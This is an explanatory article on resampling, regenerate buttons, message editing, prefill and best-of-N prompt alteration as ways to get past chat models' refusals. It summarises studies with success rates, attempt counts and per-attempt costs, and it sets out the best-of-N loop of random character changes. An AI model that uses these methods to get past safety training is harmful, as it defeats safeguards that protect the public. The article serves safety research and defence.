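# Regenerate buttons, message editing and resampling as attack surfaces in chat products

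## How a chat product produces a reply and lets the user ask for another

Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are apps and websites in which a person types messages and a language model writes the replies. Most have a button for requesting a different reply, and most let the user edit a message already sent. The companies that build the models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because each reply is generated partly at random. A model that refuses a request once may therefore answer it on a later try.

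A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can act on it. In a chat product, these include the text box and any feature that lets the user request another reply or change which replies are likely. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and pressing the retry button can be one. 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, lists *Regenerate Response* in a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, although nearly all of the entry describes ordinary uses, such as getting a second take on a question.

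### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters long by the estimate in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

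Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming first. In this invented example, "Sorry" has a probability of 90%, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") has 9%, and "The", the start of an ordinary factual answer, has 1%. On average, one reply in a hundred opens as an answer, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the model will often continue the way it began. But a reply that starts with "The" can still turn into a refusal a few words later, and one that starts with an apology can go on to give the information. The probability of a harmful reply therefore depends on the whole sequence of draws, though the effect of random sampling is easiest to see in the first token.

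Training can greatly reduce the 1% but cannot bring it to exactly zero, because the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests more generally that conventional safety training may amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion".

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. According to Modular's *Inference parameters*, a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. The effect on the three invented tokens is as follows.

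| Temperature | "Sorry" | "I" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the chance of drawing the answering token from about one in 8,000 to about one in 13. The rate of harmful replies does not necessarily rise by the same factor, because the higher temperature flattens the distribution at every step. This also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, so a long reply can become incoherent.

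Temperature 0 approximates greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Google Cloud warns that replies can still vary slightly at this setting, and that fixing the seed (the number that starts the random generator) reproduces a reply only on a best-effort basis. The seed is random by default, so two identical requests get separate draws.

A related setting, top-P, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. The software keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their probabilities add up to the chosen value, and discards the rest. With a top-P of 0.95, "Sorry" and "I" together reach 99%, so "The" is discarded. Top-P thus eliminates an answering token that training could not, but only at this step. Later in the reply, an answering token may again be probable enough to be kept.

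### What the model receives

A chat model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives with each request, so the product sends the model the whole transcript for every reply. Each message has a role. The system role holds the instructions of whoever runs the product, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. OpenAI also has a developer role, and its *Create a model response* gives instructions in the system or developer role precedence over the user's.

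Developers who build on a model handle this transcript directly through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the history on Anthropic's servers and deletes it soon after the last request. In a consumer app, the company's software handles the transcript, and the user normally writes only the user messages.

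The model cannot independently check who wrote each line. OpenAI's interface treats any message with the assistant role as the model's output from an earlier exchange. Anthropic explicitly tells developers that they may supply earlier assistant turns that Claude did not write. This lets a developer show the model sample answers in the style they want. It also lets anyone who controls the transcript attribute statements to the model that it never made, and the next reply will depend on those statements as much as on the genuine ones.

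### What each control changes

Regenerating asks the model for a new reply to the same conversation. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for interface designers, says that the button replays exactly the same input and starts a new sampling process, whereas typing "try again" sends a new message that the model interprets in context. If the model has refused and the user types "try again", the refusal stays in the transcript and influences the next reply, probably towards another refusal. Pressing the button instead removes the refusal and every message after it, so the model starts again from the same input.

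The regenerate button resamples, meaning it draws another reply for the same input. Products differ in which replies users can regenerate. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes an option that covers only the latest reply in a chat, with arrows for switching between versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help article for a model that came before GPT-6, users could retry any reply in the conversation.

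Some retry menus let the user change the model's input as well as sample a new reply. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, written for users of the college's own chat service, describes a menu with "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". The last two pass an instruction to the model.

A user who edits their own message deliberately changes the input. In ChatGPT the user clicks a pencil icon to edit, and in Gemini, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, updating a prompt automatically produces a new reply. An edit can range from a corrected typo to a different question. If the edited message is further back, the conversation continues from there on a new branch, an alternative continuation without the messages that originally followed.

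OpenAI added a dedicated branching feature to ChatGPT in September 2025. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025) reported that a new menu item copies the history up to a chosen message into a new chat and leaves the original intact. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases of abuse, but it still lets users edit and retry earlier messages in the ended chat so that they don't lose a long piece of work.

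Mostly developers, rather than users, can rewrite the assistant's words. ChatGPT and Gemini attach their edit buttons to the user's messages, while an API accepts a whole transcript, including replies the model never gave. In the special case called a prefill, the supplied text is the start of the model's next answer, and the model continues from it. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant. The developer writes the answer sentence up to an opening bracket and limits the reply to one token, and the model supplies the letter. In the invented example above, a prefill would skip the first draw, with its 90% chance of "Sorry", because someone else would already have chosen the opening.

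Temperature is also a setting in developer interfaces. ChatGPT instead lets users choose how long the model reasons before it answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. It also has settings for tone. Not every API still supports temperature and prefill. Google dropped both with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that either can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

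APIs also make resampling cheap. The API of Mistral, a French company, has a parameter for the number of replies to return per request, and Mistral bills the input only once regardless of the number. A developer who requests ten replies in one call gets ten samples, as a user would by pressing a regenerate button ten times.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Call one request sent and one reply received an attempt, and let p be the per-attempt probability, the chance that one attempt at a given request yields a harmful reply. The chance that an attempt fails is then 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of N attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful reply is whatever remains:

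1 − (1 − p)^N

If the model refuses a request 99 times out of 100, p is 1%, and the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The chance passes one half at 69 attempts and reaches 63% at 100. When p is this small, dividing it by ten multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten, so at 0.1% the chance passes one half at 693 attempts.

The curve rises quickly at first and then more slowly. With a p of 1%, the first attempt adds one percentage point to the total and the hundredth adds 0.37 points, because the attacker has probably succeeded by then. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) measured the same general pattern. The observed success rate rose with the number of replies sampled, and much of the gain came from increasing a small number of replies to a moderate one.

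Regenerating fits the independence assumption well because no draw has access to the earlier ones. Other kinds of retry fit it less well because an edit changes p from one attempt to the next, and a typed "try again" makes each attempt depend on the last. The product can also change the model or mode between attempts. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could automatically send a request to a slower reasoning mode, and after a user reached the message limit it switched to a smaller model, which may have had a different p.

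Researchers usually test a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of those requests that the model answers at least once within N attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a test of 50 harmful requests, with 100 attempts at each, no jailbreak wording and the standard temperature. The researchers read the replies themselves and found an ASR@100 of about 42%. That is the rate we would expect if every request had the same chance p of being answered on each attempt, with p equal to 0.54%. But p varies between requests, so 0.54% may not be accurate for any one of them.

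The result also depended heavily on the judge, the model or person that labels each reply harmful or harmless. When the researchers used a simple automatic judge that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 100%, but some of those replies were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. More attempts raise the chance of getting a harmful reply, but also the chance that a poor judge will mislabel a harmless one.

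### Who retries, and why

N in the formula depends heavily on who is pressing the button. A person retrying by hand is limited by patience and sometimes by a message allowance. OpenAI gave Plus and Go subscribers 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, or one every 68 seconds. If each retry counts as a message, using all 160 on one request gives an 80% chance of success when p is 1%, but only 1.6% when p is 0.01%. The newer terms for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 are looser for Free and Go users, who get unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse.

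If each attempt has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of succeeding, someone running a script that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The script doesn't need a regenerate button because it can send the same transcript again. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of data from ChatGPT, but an API is meant for automated requests, and the practical limits there are the bill and whatever monitoring the company does.

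Most people who retry presumably want a better answer and aren't attacking anything. Because replies vary, asking again often gets them one. Cloudscape gives the example of a user who stops a reply halfway because it is becoming too technical, then regenerates it without having to rephrase the question. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) recommends the controls to programmers for fixing typos, adding context, and comparing the results of different phrasings.

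Some users are especially attached to editing. When a ChatGPT update limited it to the latest message, apparently to make conversations load faster, customers in the forum thread *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* threatened to leave. Several wrote fiction with the model. One, who used it for worldbuilding, often changed a detail and continued the story from that earlier point. Another edited messages to follow tangents and manage context. Editing helps with context because a bad reply left in the transcript keeps influencing later ones, and editing a message before it removes it.

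Refusals give honest users a reason to retry too. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 can occasionally affect legitimate requests, and a student whose question about a toxin is refused may well press the button to see whether the model will answer. From the product's side, this looks the same as the first few attempts of an attack. For the same transcript, a person with no bad intent who asks again about something dangerous also has the same chance p as an attacker, per attempt, of receiving the reply that the training was supposed to prevent.

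## Sending the same harmful request ten thousand times

A script that repeatedly sends the same request does what a regenerate button does, only faster and for longer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Each model received 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. It generated one reply to each request by greedy decoding, then 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1, or about 3.1 million per model.

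The requests come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues built because they thought many papers exaggerated how well their jailbreaks worked (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024). Its judge is a small model trained to grade how much a reply would help someone carry out the request. Scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

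| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five of the 313 requests when it generated one greedy reply to each, and to about 232 when it generated 10,000. Even Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, went from one request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B refused in one reply to explain how to make a fake passport. In another reply to the same request, it warned that this was illegal, then listed general steps "for educational purposes", which earned a score of 0.75.

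The requests range from poisoning a neighbour's dog or threatening a family to posting fake reviews of a rival bar or dishonestly disputing a credit card charge. The judge grades how useful a reply is, not how much damage it could do, so the 74% counts grave and petty requests alike. With this many replies, a judge that mislabelled one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false success on 63% of requests.

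### What a hundred attempts yield

Few people will press a button 10,000 times, which would take nearly eight days under the GPT-5.5 message allowance. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues also counted successes after 100 replies per request, which is closer to what a persistent person might manage. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply to 17% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B to 11% and Phi-4 to 5%.

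The chance that at least one attempt succeeds must be lower with ten attempts than with a hundred. Each further attempt at the same request adds, on average, no more to that chance than the one before, so ten attempts should give at least a tenth of the chance that a hundred give. For Llama-3.1-8B, that puts the expected ASR@10 between 1.1% and 11%.

These figures also show how much the per-attempt probability p differs between requests. If p were the same for all of them, an ASR@100 of 11% would imply a p of 0.12%, and 10,000 attempts would succeed on practically every request. With Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded on only 74%. Some requests succeed within a hundred attempts and many more need thousands. About a quarter never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, so their p is unlikely to be above roughly 0.03%, though it may not be zero.

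The table compares a single reply from greedy decoding with 10,000 sampled replies, so part of the jump may come from turning sampling on rather than from the number of replies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that sampling makes refusals less stable, with outcomes flipping between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The proper baseline would be a single reply at temperature 1.

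Still, most of the gap must come from repetition. A single sampled reply cannot, on average, do better than a hundred of them, so turning sampling on can account for a rise to about 11% at most for Llama-3.1-8B. The rise from there to 74% happened at a constant temperature. The 11% comes from the smaller set of requests, but the difference is too large for that to explain. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* supports this with its 100-attempt test, because the single-reply baseline did use sampling. Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers when asked each request once. With 100 replies per request at the same temperature, an automatic judge following StrongREJECT's instructions found harmful answers to 50% of the requests.

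That 50% is far above the 5% to 17% that Angell and colleagues found after the same number of attempts. It was measured on an older model with requests from a different benchmark, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Readers therefore can't learn much about a model from its ASR@100 unless they know which requests and judge were used.

Some researchers recommend testing with far fewer replies per request. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* suggests that around three reveal most of the observable harmful behaviour, but the study never drew more than five, and most of a rise like Llama-3.1-8B's comes after the first hundred. Larsen also recommends at least three, which is reasonable for finding out how a model usually responds, but an attacker is looking for an unusual response.

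### Why safety rankings change with the number of attempts

Suppose that researchers test two models on 100 requests. On each attempt, Model A has a 10% chance of answering ten of the requests and no chance of answering the other 90. Model B has a 0.1% chance of answering any of the 100. After ten attempts at each request, A will have answered six or seven requests and B one. After 100 attempts they are about level, with ten for A and nine or ten for B. After 1,000, A still has ten and B has 63. Which model is safer depends on how often the attacker tries, because a few attempts succeed mainly on requests the model is fairly likely to answer, while thousands also succeed on those it rarely answers.

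Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy replies. After 100 attempts Llama looked safer, at 11% to Qwen's 17%, but somewhere past 1,000 attempts the order reversed, and Llama finished ten percentage points worse. Qwen would therefore be riskier in a consumer app with a message limit, while Llama would be riskier behind an API that anyone can script.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found a sharper reversal when they combined resampling with jailbreaks. One was GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that, when added to the request, makes a model more likely to comply. With one reply to the final prompt, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, the figures were 87% and 79%. The researchers attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare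 but severe outliers.

The same experiments suggest that attacks that appear to rely on clever wording succeed partly through resampling. Beyer and colleagues found that, of five methods that refine a prompt step by step, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, one other consistently made the prompt more effective. An attack that draws a new reply at each step gets another chance to succeed even if the wording hasn't improved. Drawing a reply also takes little computing. On Llama 3.1 8B, one step of GCG took about as much as 92 replies.

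### Estimating a rare harmful reply with fewer samples

The main experiment used more than 15 million replies from five fairly small models, and a p of one in a million would usually still have gone unnoticed. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for the alteration. Wu and Hilton (2024) had already applied importance sampling to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, but they searched for inputs that lead to a rare output, while Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed. The procedure for one request has four steps.

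1. Make the unsafe copy. The researchers run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction while the model runs produces a copy that refuses much less often.
2. Draw replies from the copy and have the judge label each one.
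3. Give every harmful reply a weight: the probability that the original model would write exactly that text, divided by the probability that the copy would. Both come from multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. Harmless replies count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of replies drawn, including the harmless ones.

For k replies, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_copy(x)

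where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if it is not.

In an invented example, the model can give only three replies to a request.

| Reply | Original model | Unsafe copy | Contribution per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | 0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.08% | 20% | 0.004 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.02% | 30% | 0.00067 |

Suppose 100 draws from the copy give 50 refusals, 22 of reply A and 28 of reply B. The weights add up to 22 × 0.004 + 28 × 0.00067, or about 0.107. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.107%, close to the true p of 0.1%. With 100 draws from the original model, there would be no harmful reply nine times out of ten, and the estimate would be zero.

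The method becomes unreliable if the copy misbehaves in different ways from the original. Suppose the copy gave reply A only once in 10,000 draws. Most runs of 100 draws would miss it and return an estimate of about 0.02%, while the occasional run that caught it once would return about 8%. A comment under *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives the example of a copy that readily insults the user with one word but almost never with another, which makes it a poor guide if the original tends to use the second word.

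To limit this, Angell and colleagues kept the copy close to the original. They blended the two models' probabilities at each token, and they could also have the copy write only the opening and the original write the rest. They chose the settings with a search on a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and 500 were enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 was about one in 200 billion, which is too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary replies.

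Importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters, so it helps developers and researchers more than someone pressing a button in an app. Pernice and Aranguri present an alternative in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They also blend a model with a less safe version, but they measure how often the blend complies at several strengths and extrapolate to the original model. They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using 100,000 ordinary replies to each of 200 harmful requests as the reference. Among requests the model had refused 100 times in a row, their method predicted which ones it would eventually answer as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling did. The method relies on a regular trend they observed in this model, which may not hold in others.

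### What harmless rewording does to the odds

More efficient estimates let Angell and colleagues test how much p depends on wording. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests on biological topics, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The paraphrases contained no jailbreak tricks and varied as requests might be expected to when different people ask for the same thing.

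Even so, p often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the most effective of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated p from about one in a million to 19% on Phi-4, and from about one in eight million to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked by sampling ordinary replies. With the paraphrase that had the highest estimate for each request, the success rate after 100 attempts was 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 31% for Phi-4, compared with 11%, 17% and 5% with the original wording.

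A user would not know in advance which paraphrase works best, but could try them all. Sending 25 paraphrases 100 times each takes 2,500 attempts, including the 100 that produced the 61% result for Llama-3.1-8B. Reaching 74% with the original wording took 10,000 attempts. In a chat product, someone who combines the edit and regenerate buttons could therefore get much more out of each attempt than someone who only regenerates, without knowing anything about jailbreaks. A developer can also learn little about a request in general from a low p for one phrasing of it.

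### Larger and deployed models

The five models are small by 2026 standards and did not reason before answering, and the researchers ran them with no filter to check the replies. Commercial chat products use larger models, often with reasoning and further safeguards, so the percentages in the first table do not apply to those products.

Single-reply tests suggest that p is now very low for some of these models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports violation rates near zero for the Claude series without an attack, though DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 11.67%. But Olmo-3-7B was also near zero when tested on one greedy reply. A request with a p of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a benchmark that samples one reply, but a long-running script would probably get an answer.

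Deployed models sometimes refuse a request on one attempt and comply with it on another. Wharton Generative AI Labs tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on, using requests for help making regulated substances. In a pilot, the researchers found substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, and they chose one from each of six drug categories. Because they deliberately looked for these substances, the result doesn't show how common such inconsistency is.

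In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent each of 90 prompts, unchanged, up to 100 times to GPT-4o and three open-weight models. On a conventional test with three replies per prompt, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored almost the same, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 replies per prompt, 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies and 5.4% of Gemma's were harmful. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 replies than with three. However, Broadwater's broad definition of failure includes gibberish and replies that avoid a harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

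The clearest counts for large commercial models come from agent tasks, in which a model operates a computer instead of answering a question. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs of hacking experiments, GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, GPT-5 refused 3 of 50, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40. If the runs were independent, someone whom GPT-5.4 refused at first would have had a 44% chance of compliance on the next attempt and an 82% chance of at least one compliance in the next three. Compliance here means only that the model took on the task, whether or not it succeeded. These compliance rates are also far higher than the one-in-thousands failure rates that Angell and colleagues measured, and none of these studies drew thousands of replies to the same chat request from a large deployed model.

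## Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the prompt is altered and resent

In 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, made thousands of attempts at each harmful request on large commercial models. They altered the prompt slightly every time, like a user who edits a refused message and sends it again. Their paper, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, describes a loop that a short program can run. The program applies an augmentation, a small random change that leaves the meaning readable, to a harmful request. It sends the altered prompt to the model, and a judge labels the reply. If the reply is harmful, the program stops. If not, it applies a new augmentation to the original request and tries again, up to N attempts.

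The program does not use failed attempts to choose later ones. It only needs to send text and read the answer, as any user of a chat product can, and does not need access to the model's parameters or token probabilities. For text, the augmentations shuffled letters inside words, capitalised letters at random and swapped a few characters for neighbouring ones. The researchers chose how strong to make these changes by checking that people could still read the result.

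The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 altered prompts per request at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged the replies. The program ignored replies of 50 words or fewer and replies that mostly repeated the request, which GPT-4o tended to mistake for harmful ones. The researchers then read every flagged reply themselves. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even incomplete information, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

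Reading the replies by hand is especially important with altered prompts, because a model may try to decode the text instead of answering it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an example from a related attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a stricter one gave it 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

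Automated judges also overcount in best-of-N attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a blind human audit of 500 replies from such an attack on a small open-weight model. Only 14% of the replies flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, however, false alarms probably made the reported success rates for some models a little too low. The program stopped when a reply was flagged, and if the researchers then rejected that reply, the request counted as a failure even if a later attempt would have succeeded.

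### Success rates and costs in 2024

The table gives the share of the 159 requests that each model answered at least once. The last column is the cost of making 100 attempts at every request.

| Model | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Cost of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 81% | 95% | $3.21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 80% | 92% | $13.11 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 66% | 89% | $8.66 |
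| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57% | 78% | $13.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 35% | 64% | $21.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 23% | 50% | $34.28 |

When the researchers sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them (one in 159) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

The early attempts are the most productive. Of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts, 53% to 71% had succeeded within 100 on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22% to 30% on the two Gemini models, where an attacker had to be more persistent. Fifty attempts were enough to jailbreak 42% of requests on GPT-4o and 34% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fifty messages is less than a third of the three-hour GPT-5.5 allowance, so a patient person could send that many by hand.

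The costs in the table make sense only as totals for all 159 requests. If so, one attempt cost about 0.02 cents on GPT-4o-mini, 0.05 cents on GPT-4o and 0.2 cents on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-4o, making 100 attempts per request costs about 11 cents for each request the model answered. Increasing that to 10,000 attempts raises the total to $866, and each additional request answered costs roughly $14. The totals grow in proportion to the number of attempts, as if the program never stopped early, so an attacker who stopped at the first success would pay less.

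The attack also works on models that accept images or sound. For images, the researchers wrote the request into a picture and varied the font, size, colour and position of the text. After 7,200 attempts, success rates ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus, and were lower than for text on every model. For audio, they varied the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a spoken request, with success rates of 59% to 87% on four models.

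The attack also worked on two defended systems. A version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful replies from inside the model, answered 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model. The other system was Cygnet, a commercial product from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet, but the rate rose to 67% when the researchers added a system prompt that made the model write in the same garbled style as the request. The defence cut off about 90% of the replies that the judge flagged there, but only after some of the harmful information had appeared.

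Best-of-N needs fewer attempts when combined with other jailbreaks. With an optimised text in front of each request, the attack on GPT-4o reached an 86% success rate after 149 attempts, compared with 6,000 without the added text.

### Altered prompts compared with plain resampling

Because the program draws a new reply each time, some of its successes would have happened without altering the prompt. To find out how many, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. They published these baseline results only as curves and as ratios to the results with altered prompts. Calculated from those ratios, the success rate of plain resampling at temperature 1 was about 2.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19% on GPT-4o. With altered prompts, the same number of attempts gave 57%, 23% and 66%.

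These figures correct for what is probably a swap of two model names in the paper's text. The text lists a 22-fold gain for GPT-4o and a 3.5-fold gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also lists the two models' success rates after 500 attempts in the opposite order to the paper's cost table. Correcting the swap would make the 22-fold gain Sonnet's, which also fits with Sonnet having answered only one of 159 plain requests on the first attempt. The appendix curves for the other models also show altered prompts well ahead of unaltered ones.

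A ratio measured at 500 attempts may not hold for longer attacks, because plain resampling keeps producing rare replies. Angell and colleagues reached a 74% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 unchanged attempts, though on a different set of requests. Altering the prompt saves an attacker many attempts, but it may add less to the final success rate when the attacker is willing to make very many.

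At temperature 0, altering the prompt matters even more, because the same prompt then produces nearly the same reply. Sending the unaltered prompt 500 times did hardly better than sending it once on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the success rate of the full best-of-N attack fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus when the researchers repeated it at temperature 0. The largest drop for text was 27.7 points, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each altered prompt is a new input with its own most probable reply, and the attacker needs only one of those replies to be harmful. A company that fixed the temperature at 0 would therefore make the regenerate button almost useless to attackers, but they could still use the edit button.

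Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, had found the same effect shortly before. They used greedy decoding, so that resampling an unchanged prompt would gain nothing, and made 25 random changes to each of 450 harmful prompts. On the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families, the success rate rose by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B complied with one request after a change to a single character.

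Such a comparison is easy to run badly. In a later experiment, reported in *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 and found that they had in effect repeated a single attempt. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests. They recommend that researchers report how many of the replies are different, because reading replies one at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

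### Why altering the prompt helps

Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's success to variance rather than to any particular alteration. They argue that the alterations add randomness to the input and sampling adds more to the output, so with enough attempts, one succeeds.

Random alterations can help the attacker even if they are as likely to lower the per-attempt success probability p as to raise it. Because p cannot fall below zero, a small p can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose a plain request has a p of one in 10,000, and an alteration is equally likely to multiply this by 100 or divide it by 100. Half of the altered prompts then have a p of 1% and the other half one in a million, so the average is about 0.5%, or fifty times the original. At least one of a hundred attempts succeeds about 1% of the time with the plain request, and about 39% of the time with a new alteration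 for each attempt. If p started near one half, it could fall about as far as it could rise, and the alterations would help much less.

The variance account can explain why the attack's advantage over plain resampling is largest on models that almost always refuse. It is also consistent with the researchers finding no clear pattern in which alterations worked. When they gave models lists of altered prompts that had succeeded and failed, the models could not describe a difference. In the audio experiments, the researchers found no clear relationship between the alterations that worked and the content of the request.

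Some requests consistently took more attempts than others. The researchers ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models mostly had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The number of attempts for the same request could still differ greatly between two runs on the same model.

Each successful prompt was also resent 100 times unchanged to test whether it had worked only through luck in sampling. If so, a prompt that had taken a thousand attempts to find would almost never work again. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again 46.0% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 44.7% on Claude 3 Opus, 26.4% on GPT-4o-mini, 24.3% on GPT-4o, 15.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, the averages were slightly higher, from 15.0% to 51.7%, and most prompts worked either almost every time or almost never.

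Hughes and colleagues emphasise how unreliable these prompts are, and conclude that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding prompts that work consistently. But a prompt that works a quarter of the time is far more effective than a plain request that works once in thousands. Part of the average comes from easy requests, which would succeed again with almost any wording. Even so, rates this high suggest that the program often succeeds by finding an altered prompt with an unusually high p, and that a user who found one could press the regenerate button and expect another harmful reply fairly soon.

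Biroli separated the two sources of randomness by making 100 altered versions of each request and drawing 300 replies to each version. Most of these experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, but character changes gave results with the same structure. Some alterations of a request succeeded more often than others, even if people and models can't explain why. A simple statistical predictor accounted for 69% of the variation between versions, using the model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it wrote anything.

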